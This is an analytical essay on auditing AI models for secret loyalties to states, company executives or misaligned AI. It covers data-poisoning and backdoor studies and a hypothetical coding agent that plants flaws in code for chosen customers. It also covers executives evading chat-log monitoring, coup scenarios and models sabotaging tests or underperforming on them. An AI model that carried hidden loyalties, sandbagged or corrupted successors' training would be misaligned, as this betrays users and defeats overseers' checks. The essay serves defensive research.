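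The more serious part of the objection is that attackers respond to defences. Suppose that the state could make the model loyal either to its leader or to an obscure foundation that it controls. Loyalty to the foundation would require more training, so the chance of success is 0.15 instead of 0.2. If the company tests for neither loyalty, the state will choose loyalty to its leader, and the score is 0.24 as before.

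Suppose the company spends its whole testing budget on the leader, which cuts the chance of missing that loyalty from 0.5 to 0.1. The leader's score falls to 0.048, but a state that expects this test will use the foundation instead, which scores 0.18. If the company splits the budget, so that the chance of missing each loyalty is 0.3, the state will go back to its leader and the score will be 0.144. A defender who allows for the state's response would therefore split the budget, even though concentrating on the leader would be better if the state's choice were fixed.

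Cox recommended two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence based on those predictions. He and his colleagues describe these models in a passage quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*.

Supporters of the product formula objected that small examples like these don't show that the alternative would work for a realistic list of threats. The objection has some force for secret loyalties, because the defender would have to guess which fronts and methods each attacker could use, how much the attacker knows about the tests, and what it would do if every option looked bad, such as give up. Still, one small example is enough to show that ranking by fixed scores can misdirect effort.

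NIST recognises the same problem and calls it threat shifting. An attacker who meets a new safeguard may wait, pick a less protected target, put more resources into the attack or change the method. NIST adds that sophisticated attackers tend to look for the easiest way to attack, and that their behaviour is not always predictable.

### Ranges, scenarios and revision

A defender can keep the score and guard against some of these problems, most simply by using ranges, which NIST suggests as one way of expressing uncertainty. If the chance that the state tries is between 0.1 and 0.5, its score is between 0.08 and 0.40. If the executive's chance of trying is between 0.01 and 0.15, his score is between about 0.05 and 0.72. The state's range lies entirely inside the executive's, so these estimates don't settle which of them ranks first. The terrorist group stays below both, since its score can't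 exceed 0.012 however likely it is to try. Using ranges for the other three estimates as well would widen all these results.

Comparing complete scenarios lets experts account for the link between an attacker's decision to try and the chance of success. In one scenario, a state that knows a company's security is poor recruits an engineer there shortly before the company hands most of its research to AI systems. In another, an executive has an AI system make the next model loyal to him while he controls the team that would review it. A vivid story can seem likelier than it is, though, so it makes sense to write down the separate estimates as well.

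NIST also warns that the starting point of an assessment can bias it, so that people overlook some risks. Everything so far has started from a list of attackers. A second assessment could start from the harm, by identifying which model would do the most damage if it were disloyal and who could gain access to it. For a model that will help build its successors, this might add a data supplier or a cloud company that nobody had thought of as an attacker.

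Regularly revising the ranking partly solves the problem of attackers adapting. NIST regards risk assessments as valid only for a limited time, because threats and systems change. A worsening arms race would justify raising the estimate for states, and better AI hacking tools would justify reassessing terrorists. A change in who can approve training data should alter the figures for executives and engineers. A company's own tests should also prompt a revision, since an attacker who learns that it tests for loyalty to a country's leader may already be looking for someone else to make the model loyal to. A company that revises its list once a year could be most of a year behind such an attacker, so it would do better to predict how attackers are likely to respond before it chooses its tests.

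## How strong is the case for testing for loyalty to nation-states?

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. A state could use a secretly loyal model to spy, sabotage software or weapons, influence public opinion, or gain some control over the AI systems that build later ones.

To spy for a nation-state, a model would only have to pass on what officials show it. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. Forethought suggests building a demonstration model that shares national security information with a foreign adversary, to press AI companies to improve their defences. For weapons, Banerjee and Aarne describe an autonomous drone that works normally until it detects a particular marking and then fails to engage the target, which it could do without any information about whom it was serving.

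Control over AI development would be most useful to a state that had fallen behind. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) that the most capable Chinese model it had tested trailed the American frontier by about eight months. A state that far behind could steal an American model, but the copy would soon be out of date, whereas a secret loyalty that passed from each American model to the next would stay useful.

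Banerjee and Aarne base their judgement partly on what states have already done to other critical technologies. They mention Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, and Triton, which attacked industrial control systems. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, so America's rivals are not the only states that carry out such attacks. These cases show that states will take risks to sabotage important technology, though neither involved changing what an AI model does. Banerjee and Aarne think states are unlikely to sabotage a model merely to make it less capable until AI matters more to weapons or the race between the United States and China becomes urgent.

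### A hypothetical attack in 2028

Banerjee and Aarne open with a hypothetical scenario set in late 2028, when AI agents write about 95% of new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese intelligence there has spent years and billions of dollars finding or planting flaws in one system after another, but defenders often patch them before anyone can use them. Compromising one popular coding agent would reach the whole economy at once.

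In the story, Chinese operatives steal the credentials of engineers at a leading AI company, learn how it filters its training data, and place material that will pass the filters in public code repositories. The company's next coding agent adds subtle flaws to code that appears to be American, at a rate low enough to pass for ordinary error. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies install the code, and Chinese intelligence uses the flaws to get into financial, military and industrial systems. The company discovers the problem after nine months. By then nobody can tell which code is flawed, and much of it has to be rewritten.

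The plan is economically plausible, since one success would replace thousands of separate break-ins. But the agent in the story is closer to a backdoored model than to a loyal one in Kwon's strict sense. It recognises a certain kind of customer and adds a certain kind of flaw to the work it does for them, and it may have no representation of China as the beneficiary. An auditor who asked it about Taiwan, or compared how it treated Chinese and Japanese companies, might find nothing wrong, because the flaws would appear only in work for Americans. A test for loyalty to a state therefore has to vary the possible victim as well as the possible beneficiary.

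### Poisoning from outside or getting inside

The scenario combines two routes that a state could also use separately. One is to poison public data, which requires no break-in and leaves little evidence linking the state to the attack. But the state lacks control over what the model learns, which Banerjee and Aarne compare to "spray and pray".

An attacker needs little material to plant a backdoor, at least a simple one. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but 100 were not. The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need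 to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

Souly and colleagues draw cautious conclusions from this result. When they continued training on clean data, a second backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German, gradually weakened. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, or whether more complex behaviour would take more documents. Banerjee and Aarne think the result suggests that a few samples could poison models of any size. They may be right, but leading models are far larger than the 13 billion parameters tested.

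The other route is to get inside the company, by hacking or by recruiting an employee. A state with inside access could study the filters and alter the data used in later training. It could also replace the finished model with its own version, so that it wouldn't have to rely on poisoned data taking effect. Forethought suspected in January 2026 that leading AI companies could not reliably prevent such a swap. But each of these actions can leave evidence, such as a strange login, an unexplained edit or a model file that doesn't match the approved one. A recruited employee might also confess.

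Inside access matters more if the state wants something subtler than a trigger. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to favour the United Kingdom and had it write short answers to everyday requests. They removed every answer with a detectable reference to the country and trained other models on the rest. One of these, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then named the UK about half the time when asked for its favourite in various categories, while models trained on clean data almost never did.

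Filtering barely helped. A second model, which was told the poisoning method and the target country, flagged less than 6% of the poisoned answers, and GPT-4.1 still named the UK 56% of the time after training on the rest. When another model rewrote every answer before training, GPT-4.1 named the UK 44% of the time.

This attack would be harder for an outsider than planting triggers as Souly and colleagues did, because it depends on the *share* of data that is poisoned. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000, and in their main experiments all the data was poisoned. A state scattering documents across the web could hardly supply 40% of a developer's data. It might manage that for one specialised dataset if it controlled the supplier or had someone on the team. Even then it couldn't be sure of the result, because the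 strength of the effect varied unpredictably when the researchers tried the attack with 30 public figures.

### From a preference to a strategy

A model can name the UK as its favourite country without working for the British government. In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Kwon says there is a large gap between such a preference and a strategic loyalty. He hopes that filters could catch an attempt to turn one into the other, because some of the extra training data would have to be about the principal. He admits that Phantom Transfer weakens this hope, because its training answers look innocent and nobody yet knows what in them carries the preference.

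Banerjee and Aarne, by contrast, think a sophisticated loyalty differs from a simple backdoor mainly in how capable the model is, so a technique that produces a mild bias today could produce a schemer when applied to a more capable model. If they are right, a state doesn't need to invent a new technique and can wait for more capable models.

Greater capability alone probably wouldn't turn a preference for Britain into secret loyalty, though. A more capable model would be better at planning for Britain's benefit, but it would also need to be disposed to do so in secret, against the rest of its training. Researchers could test this by repeating Phantom Transfer on more capable models and checking whether the preference affects consequential decisions, such as which country's supplier an AI agent chooses for a contract. The published experiments measured stated favourites, so they don't settle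 the disagreement.

A preference that a model shows all the time is also fairly easy to find. When Draganov and colleagues asked direct questions of models trained to favour Ronald Reagan, a judging model flagged something odd in every evaluation, though it also did so in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Direct questions worked much less well when the preference depended on a trigger. A state that wanted to avoid discovery would presumably choose a conditional preference.

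### Tests that already target a state

American officials already test Chinese models for signs of the Chinese government's influence. According to a government memo described in Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models*, the State and Commerce Departments ask models standard questions in Chinese and English and measure how closely the answers follow official Chinese positions. The State Department also has a set of test questions called CCP (Chinese Communist Party)-Narrative-Bench, which Banerjee and Aarne think can reliably identify systematic bias.

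The best-known results concern the Chinese developer DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, and the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. NIST's later *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* tested a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, with a larger set of questions. That model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic.

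These tests cover what a model says about politics. The security company CrowdStrike tested what a model does when it writes code, which is closer to the danger in the 2028 scenario. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned subjects the party probably considers sensitive. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, CrowdStrike used 50 coding tasks, with 121 variations of wording and five attempts at each, for a total of 30,250 tests.

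The "50%" is a relative increase. The Hacker News (2025) reports that 19% of the code had flaws when the prompt contained no sensitive words, compared with 27.2% when the model was told it was working on an industrial control system in Tibet, a rise of about eight percentage points. Some of the 121 variations would have looked worse than others by luck, so the Tibet result is less persuasive on its own than the finding that mentioning Falun Gong or the Uyghurs had a similar effect.

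An eight-point rise is also much easier to detect than the smaller rise a careful attacker would choose. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference), an auditor would need about 400 pieces of code from each group to detect a rise from 19% to 27.2%, and about 25,000 from each to detect a rise from 19% to 20%.

### Bias, compliance or loyalty

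These results have at least three possible explanations. The model may have picked up an open bias from its training data, one that anyone can find by asking it questions. Its developer may be complying with a law on what models may say. Or somebody may have given it a hidden loyalty. Only the last is both deliberate and secret, though a user might see the same slanted answer in each case.

The Kimi results fit censorship for a domestic audience better than a covert campaign abroad. A state trying to win over foreigners would presumably care most about English, Spanish and Arabic, where the bias was weakest. Chinese-language training data may also contain more of the party's own material. DeepSeek's answers aren't consistently pro-China either. In *Echoes of Power* (2025), which compares American and Chinese models, DeepSeek called China a "whole-process people's democracy", while ChatGPT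 described a one-party state, but on some other questions DeepSeek was closer than ChatGPT to the American view. A secretly loyal model might do this as cover, but a mixture of training data is a simpler explanation.

The insecure code is harder to explain as compliance, because a censorship law gives a developer no reason to write bad software. VentureBeat accused DeepSeek of "weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance", which implies an intent that the tests can't establish. A hidden loyalty to Beijing doesn't explain the Tibet result well either, because China governs Tibet and flaws in an industrial control system there would put Chinese infrastructure at risk. It seems more likely that training the model to avoid certain subjects made its work worse whenever they came up. An auditor could check by requesting code for sensitive customers, including some that Beijing would want to sabotage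 and some that it wouldn't. If the flaws appeared mainly in code for the customers Beijing would want to sabotage, loyalty would become a much better explanation.

American models have national leanings too. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared the internal workings of pairs of models to find features that one had and the other lacked, without deciding in advance what to look for. Alibaba's Qwen had a feature connected with support for the Chinese Communist Party, and Meta's Llama had one connected with American exceptionalism. Strengthening the second feature made Llama assert American superiority. Either feature could have arisen without anyone planting it. The method is designed to find differences, so a comparison of two American models could easily miss a leaning they share.

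No one appears to have publicly shown that a state has installed a secret loyalty in an AI model. Banerjee and Aarne argue that attacks on the integrity of models are already happening, but their example is Pliny the Liberator, who acted alone. The lack of a public example involving a state is only weakly reassuring, because RAND's experts said that many state attacks had stayed secret. But without one, the case for testing rests on what states want and could do.

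### What holds states back

Banerjee and Aarne say the main restraint on states is the risk of being identified, which could damage their diplomatic relations and lead to retaliation. Investigators often struggle to trace a hacker, but if a model keeps helping one country, that country becomes a suspect. This isn't proof, since another country could have planted the loyalty to frame it, but the suspected state's AI companies might still lose foreign customers. In the 2028 scenario, Chinese companies gain market share after the discovery, which seems doubtful if anyone suspected China.

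Fear of retaliation should deter a state more from using a compromised model than from planting one. Shutting down a rival's banks could start a war, but a state might still want the ability to do it in case a war came anyway. Such a model would do nothing unusual in peacetime, when most testing would take place.

States also have cheaper ways to get much of what a loyal model would give them.

| Aim | What the model would do | Strategic judgement needed | Existing alternative |
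|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Leak what users show it | Some | Hacking, human agents |
| Sabotage of code | Write flaws for chosen customers | Little | Finding flaws in existing software |
| Sabotage of weapons | Fail on seeing a marking | None | Attacking the weapon's other software |
| Influence | Favour the state's account of events | Little | Publishing material that models cite |
| Hold over AI development | Make its successors loyal | A great deal | Theft, which gives only a copy |

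The alternative to planting a secret loyalty looks best when a government wants influence, because it can publish articles that models will cite. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on the conflicts between Israel and Hamas, Ukraine and Russia, and Taiwan and China, and told them to cite their sources. FDD found what it calls state-aligned propaganda in 57% of the answers. That figure depends on which outlets count as state-aligned, and FDD included Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds, alongside Russia's Pravda. Still, a government that can get its articles cited by three leading models has little reason to risk tampering with them to gain influence.

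Someone who wants to misuse an AI agent may not need to make it loyal either. CAISI tried to hijack agents by planting malicious instructions in the material they were working on. NIST reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulation, some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or stole login details.

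A state's easier alternatives to a secret loyalty are weakest when it wants influence over AI development, because stealing one model gives it no influence over the next. They are next weakest for sabotage through a coding agent, which could reach many systems at once. Testing for loyalty to states therefore makes most sense for models that write a lot of important code or help to build other models. The US government's published tests for Chinese influence mostly concern political answers, where a state has the least need of a secret loyalty and evaluators can find bias most easily. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers coding and cyber tasks, but it measures how well the model performs and doesn't compare its work for different countries.

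### How the list changes with the country

Which states deserve the most thorough tests depends on who made the model and who uses it. A government can put pressure on companies in its own territory, so it may not need to break in. The developer's home government therefore belongs on the list for every model, such as China for DeepSeek and the United States for OpenAI. States with a strong reason to harm or spy on the user come next.

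A Taiwanese ministry with an American coding model would probably test for loyalty to China first, because China has a motive, and then to the United States, because it has access. A Chinese bank running Llama would start with the United States. An American agency using an American model has good reason to begin with China and Russia, but Banerjee and Aarne, who write mainly for the US government, also want independent oversight to protect the models it buys from "domestic capture". Testers can't entirely leave out allies either, since one of the state-aligned outlets that FDD found most often was Anadolu, the state news agency of Turkey, a NATO member.

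A government that uses another country's tests checks only for loyalty to the states that country suspects. If a Brazilian ministry adopted the US State Department's questions unchanged, it would test the American models it uses for sympathy with Beijing but not with Washington.

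## How strong is the case for testing for loyalty to company insiders?

A state that wants to tamper with a model from inside a company needs an employee's help, or at least their password. Employees can also tamper with a model for their own reasons, and the company's leaders may be better placed to do so than anyone who works for them.

### Engineers, recruits and executives

The table compares three kinds of insider. The entries on punishment are partly guesswork, because so few cases have reached a court.

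| Insider | Access | Cover | Skill | Fear of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer acting alone or for a cause | Hands-on, but often to one part of training | Changing data and code is the job | High, with no outside help | Strong |
| Employee recruited by a state | The same, plus whatever the state's hackers can reach | The same | Backed by the state's own researchers | Mixed, since the state may also threaten or reward |
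| Senior executive | Authority over the whole process | Can present unusual access as a business need | Often limited, but can direct staff or AI systems | A great deal to lose, but influence over internal reviews |

Banerjee and Aarne point out that junior staff who train models can handle the data and weights without attracting the attention an executive would. If a chief executive asked to edit a training dataset, people would probably remember it. But Banerjee thinks installing a secret loyalty will be too hard for a single researcher without a lot of help from AI.

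An employee recruited by a state has more help. Forethought expects rival powers to have insiders in each other's leading AI projects, and thinks a few of them could achieve a lot if their government supported them with hacking and research on how to install loyalties. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) described the risk that authoritarian governments pressure their citizens abroad into spying. An employee under that pressure might fear his own government more than an American court. Tests for loyalty to states already cover employees recruited in these ways.

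That leaves engineers with their own aims, who are numerous and mostly little known, and executives, who are few and usually well known. Testing for loyalty to a company's five most senior people would take a hundredth as many conversations as testing for loyalty to 500 engineers.

### Why executives might rank first

Besides authority and cover, executives can get access to models that don't refuse. AI companies keep versions without the usual safety training for internal research, and Forethought quotes OpenAI as saying that it trains its internal versions to help even when a request is unsafe. A chief executive could demand access to such a model and use it to plant a hidden loyalty, while an engineer who asked the ordinary version to do so might be refused and leave a record of the attempt.

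Automation should widen the gap. As AI systems take over research, a company needs fewer engineers, and it may give fewer of the remaining ones access to its most powerful models. With fewer engineers, there are fewer people who could tamper with a model, but also fewer who might notice someone else doing it. If Banerjee is right that leaders' jobs will be among the last to be automated, executives should move up the ranking as automation advances, even if their characters and motives stay the same.

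Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains what an executive could do with such a model. Coups have always needed many people, and soldiers or officials can refuse to take part. The paper argues that advanced AI removes this obstacle in three ways. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey them alone, build systems that are secretly loyal to them, or keep the most powerful AI for themselves.

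A secret loyalty extends the executive's influence beyond the company. An army would be unlikely to buy robots that openly obeyed the head of an AI company, but it might buy secretly loyal ones if they obeyed its own commanders in every test. AI systems that are openly obedient inside the company make it possible to build in such loyalties. In one of Forethought's examples, a developer replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction, after managers argue that further ethical limits would harm productivity. If told to put hidden loyalties into the next generation of AI systems, that system would help as long as the instruction was legal, even if it was unethical.

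Another example is set in 2030, after the US government has merged the country's leading AI work into one project under a fictional Dr Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Later he begins to fear that the Pentagon will turn his technology into a weapon, and his AI adviser proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Nobody outside the project has AI that can detect the loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, combat robots surround the White House on Reeves's orders.

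Reeves has no plan to seize power when he takes the job, and Forethought suggests that real leaders might also consider it only when a clear opportunity appears. If so, an executive's past conduct is a poor guide to the risk. Forethought's account supports a high score for harm, but it is almost no help in scoring likelihood because Forethought makes no claim about how many leaders would try.

It does suggest when to test. An audit in Reeves's last year would have come too late, because by then his AI was far ahead of any auditor's, and Forethought adds that a leader could tell a loyal model to underperform on tests of its abilities. Installing the first loyalty should be the hardest step, since other models in the company might notice and object. Auditors could therefore also test the AI systems that do the research, by giving them a fake instruction from the chief executive to build a hidden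 loyalty into the next model. A system that complied might not be secretly loyal to anyone, but an executive could use it to make other models secretly loyal.

### What would hold an executive back

For now, an executive who wanted to install a secret loyalty would need help from people who might reveal the plan. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that installing one in a prominent model took so much technical work that somebody would very probably notice. It also listed cases of subordinates who refused improper orders or exposed wrongdoing. In the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, for example, senior US Justice Department officials resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon.

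Employees can stay silent about wrongdoing for a long time, though. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as warnings about what leaders do when nobody holds them to account. Volkswagen is the closest parallel, because its diesel cars carried software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Employees who knew kept quiet for years. The fraud eventually came out, and Volkswagen had to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle the American allegations.

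The legal risk is hard to judge because it is unclear whether computer-crime law covers authorised staff, especially a chief executive, who can give himself permission for almost anything. Fraud would be a more obvious charge if the company had sold the model as trustworthy, and leaders of both Theranos and Enron went to prison for fraud. Exposure would also ruin the executive commercially, because few customers would keep a model that was loyal to the chief executive of the company that made it, and much of an AI executive's fortune is usually in the company's shares.

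These deterrents work best against insiders with modest ambitions. It would be foolish to risk a fortune and a prison sentence to get slightly better press coverage. But an insider who expected to end up controlling the government might not care about the share price, and might also expect to control the prosecutors.

An executive with modest ambitions can also influence the model openly, which is easier than giving it a secret loyalty. He can approve a published policy on how it discusses politics, regulation or the company itself, much as a newspaper's owner sets an editorial line. Banerjee and Aarne think the boundary between editorial standards and enforced loyalty is already blurred in human organisations. People may criticise a published policy, but the executive doesn't need a conspiracy to carry it out. He can't use one for aims he must keep secret, such as hiding evidence from the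 board or gaining control of the company's military products. Testers checking for loyalty to an executive should concentrate on situations like those, and spend less effort on whether the model's answers match his politics.

The case for testing models for secret loyalty to executives is good, though it depends on how much damage executives could do and how few tests they require. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely they are to try to make a model secretly loyal to them. For engineers with their own aims, the same effort would probably achieve more if it went into controlling who can change the training data.

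### The thefts at Google

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, shows how an insider at a leading AI developer can work against the company unnoticed. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he copied confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described the chips, networking equipment and software in the data centres where Google trains its AI models. Meanwhile, he discussed a senior job with one Chinese start-up, and he later founded another. According to prosecutors cited in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China to make it look as if he was at the office.

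A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He received a sentence of one day less than a year for the thefts. The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage counts (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing against his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

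Ding stole information, and nobody accused him of changing a model. His case is evidence that an engineer can abuse his access for about a year, even at a company that, as Axios noted, had long invested in counter-espionage. Installing a loyalty would require different access, and the loyalty would have to work, so the case isn't evidence that an engineer could succeed at it. One prosecution also can't show how often insiders at AI companies turn against their employers.

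The outcome suggests that prosecution deters less than the law's maximum penalties imply. Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years and each espionage count up to fifteen, but the standard range for Ding's sentence was zero to six months, and the judge went above it. Economic espionage law applies most clearly to someone recruited by a foreign government, but the espionage charges failed. A court might punish tampering more severely, but there is no precedent to deter an engineer who is considering it.

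The dispute also shows how hard it can be to tell whether an insider was recruited or is acting for himself. If Ding had tampered with a model, an auditor in 2023 would not have known whether to test for loyalty to him, his start-up or the Chinese state. The start-up would have been easy to miss because, according to prosecutors, he never told Google about it.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk

In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's new model, Grok 4, was looking up the opinions of xAI's owner, Elon Musk, before answering some controversial questions. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok about Israel and Palestine and found that 54 of its 64 citations referred to Musk's views. In *Grok* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison describes asking the model which side it supported, with a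 one-word answer. Grok searched for Musk's posts on the conflict and replied "Israel".

Willison doubted that anyone had planned this. When he asked Grok for its system prompt, the instructions it repeated did not mention Musk and told it to look for sources representing all sides. When he asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran broader searches and wrote a long comparison of the arguments. When another user asked the original question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". Willison's best guess was that the model had learned that xAI made it and that Musk owned xAI, so it looked up Musk's views when asked for its own opinion.

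xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later. It added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A note in an earlier revision said that a fix to the model itself was also on the way, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025), so xAI apparently did not expect a written instruction to be enough.

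The company had an obvious interest in calling the behaviour unintended, but Willison independently reached the same view, and a conspirator would hardly have let every user see the model's searches. The episode is very weak evidence about whether executives will try to install loyalties. It is better evidence that audits can raise false alarms, because a simple audit for loyalty to Musk would have come back positive that month.

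Another incident involving Grok was deliberate. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) cites a statement by xAI's head of engineering, Igor Babuschkin, that someone had changed the model's standing instructions to exclude sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. This comes closer to a secret loyalty, since somebody meant to protect particular people. But a written instruction is much easier to find than a trained disposition, especially if the model repeats it on request. An employee could also make such a change to please an executive who never asked for it, so knowing who benefits would not show who was responsible.

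### Looking for the attacker's instructions

Banerjee proposes that companies catch insiders by monitoring their staff's chat logs. He expects that an insider will need the company's AI researcher to install a loyalty, and will have to tell it what to do in more or less ordinary language that is specific enough to direct the work. He thinks a human probably couldn't disguise such instructions easily. The logs should remain readable even if the AI systems' work becomes too advanced for anyone to follow.

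This is a promising way to catch an engineer acting alone, who would need the AI's help and could not turn off the logging. It works much less well against an executive. Forethought warns that chief executives could demand access to powerful models "without monitoring" by arguing that this would make them more productive or reduce the company's legal liability. Even if logs existed, the people reading them might work for the executive. An AI workforce that already obeyed the executive openly might also understand a hint that meant nothing to an outside reader.

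The message may not stand out, either. Safety researchers deliberately build *model organisms*, models with a known flaw, to test detection methods, and some of these models have secret loyalties. A safety researcher's request to an AI researcher would look much like an attacker's. A company would have to check each request against a list of approved projects, and an insider on an approved project could say the request was part of that work.

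A state could avoid the company's chat logs by doing most of the work on its own computers and using its recruit only to deliver the result. Anyone who doesn't need an AI to do the research could avoid them too. Lamerton and Roger did not need automated research to give their models a narrow loyalty, although those models were much smaller than a leading company's. A misaligned AI acting for itself would need no human instructions.

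Still, chat logs would help most with obscure engineers, because it is impractical to test for loyalty to each one. Executives can escape the logs, but they are few enough to test for by name. To make the logs cover executives too, a company would have to ensure that no one person can switch off the logging and have someone outside the executives' control read the logs.

### Deference, admiration and hidden service

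A model that favours its developer's chief executive could be deferring to the developer, repeating admiration from its training data, or secretly serving the executive. Auditors have to tell these apart, which is difficult because models commonly favour AI companies without being secretly loyal to anyone.

Finke and Casper prompted 21 models in 25 ways for views on 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. Responses from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI models were gentler about their own makers' controversies than about other companies'. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear sign of this bias. For xAI, the bias was 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean complete favour to xAI and complete hostility to everyone else. A user would be unlikely to notice a bias this size in ordinary conversation. Finke and Casper measured favour to companies, not to individual executives,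 and don't know whether developers caused the bias on purpose.

The bias also depends on the task, so an auditor can't measure a model's normal favouritism once and subtract it from every later result. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports an experiment in which models read a post labelled with a company's name and estimated the chance that large language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035. Labelling the post "OpenAI" didn't change the estimates of two OpenAI models, and labelling it "Google" slightly lowered the estimate of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

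Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) describe a more useful technique in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. They had models assign positive and negative words to pairs of names, and the models strongly favoured their own names, companies and chief executives. When they used GPT-4o without the usual instruction telling it what it was, its preference for the name "GPT" disappeared. The preference returned when they told it that it was ChatGPT. When they told it that it was Gemini, it almost always gave the positive words to "Gemini". Models even favoured an invented system called Kingo when told that they were Kingo.

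This kind of deference changes with the identity the model is given, but loyalty to one person should not. The table gives predictions of what an auditor might see after changing that identity, and after three other changes to a test, though results from real models will be less clear-cut.

| Change to the test | Deference to the developer | Learned admiration | Hidden service to one person |
|---|---|---|---|
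| Tell the model that another company made it | Favour moves to the other company's chief | Little change | Little change |
| Run the test on other companies' models | They favour their own chiefs | They admire the same person | They show no special favour |
| Say that the executive has left | Favour moves to the successor | Little change | Little change, unless the loyalty is to the office |
| Set the executive against the company | The model sides with the company | Could go either way | The model sides with the executive |

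The last change is probably the most informative, because it resembles the situations in which a secret loyalty would do real damage. An auditor could ask the model to advise a company's directors on the chief executive's plan to sell some of its data centres cheaply to a firm he owns, and then repeat the test with another executive as the buyer. A model that merely defers to its developer should warn the directors both times. If it recommends the sale only when the chief executive would benefit, and hides his interest in it, admiration for him is no longer a convincing explanation.

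Founders will be the hardest insiders to test for, because a model might side with its founder against the board out of ordinary deference. Grok 4, for example, looked up Musk's views in order to align itself with xAI, as though his opinions were the company's. Telling the model that another company made it could help, since ordinary deference should then weaken. But false identities don't always work. When Lehr and colleagues told Gemini that it was ChatGPT, its preference for its own name over "GPT" fell to about zero but did not reverse. Newer models may be harder to fool, and one with a secret loyalty might recognise the false identity as a test.

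## Does misaligned AI belong on the same list?

An auditor can test a model for loyalty to an executive or a government because each has a name and interests that outsiders can work out. A misaligned AI may have neither, but like an executive or a government, it can be both attacker and principal. It is an attacker if it tampers with the training of a later model, and also the principal if that model then works for its benefit.

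Suppose the company behind the invented coding model has an AI agent prepare the training data for the next version. The agent's own training has unintentionally taught it to pursue high test scores by any means. If it slips in examples that teach the next version the same goal, it becomes an attacker. The agent has no secret loyalty itself, because nobody gave it this goal deliberately, but the next version's goal is hidden and was deliberately put there by the agent.

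It is harder to say whether the agent is also a principal. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* counts a model as loyal only if it wants to advance someone's interests as such, not if it merely wants the same things. By that definition, the next version isn't loyal to the agent, because it only shares the agent's goal. Loyalty to one particular model would also be an odd thing to plant, since companies retire old models and the successor would need a way to recognise its predecessor. An AI that wanted its goals to outlast it would probably do better to pass them on directly. A test for loyalty to a named earlier model could therefore find nothing even if that model had done the tampering.

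### How one misaligned generation shapes the next

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a paper from Apollo Research, describes a "misalignment cycle" that could begin when a company hands research to an AI agent without knowing that the agent is misaligned. The agent influences how the next model learns, perhaps by corrupting its training data or the system that scores its answers during training. It may also sabotage the tests that would have exposed the change. The company then believes the new model is safe and uses it to help develop the model after that. Since each model is more capable than the last, each can do more damage and hide it better.

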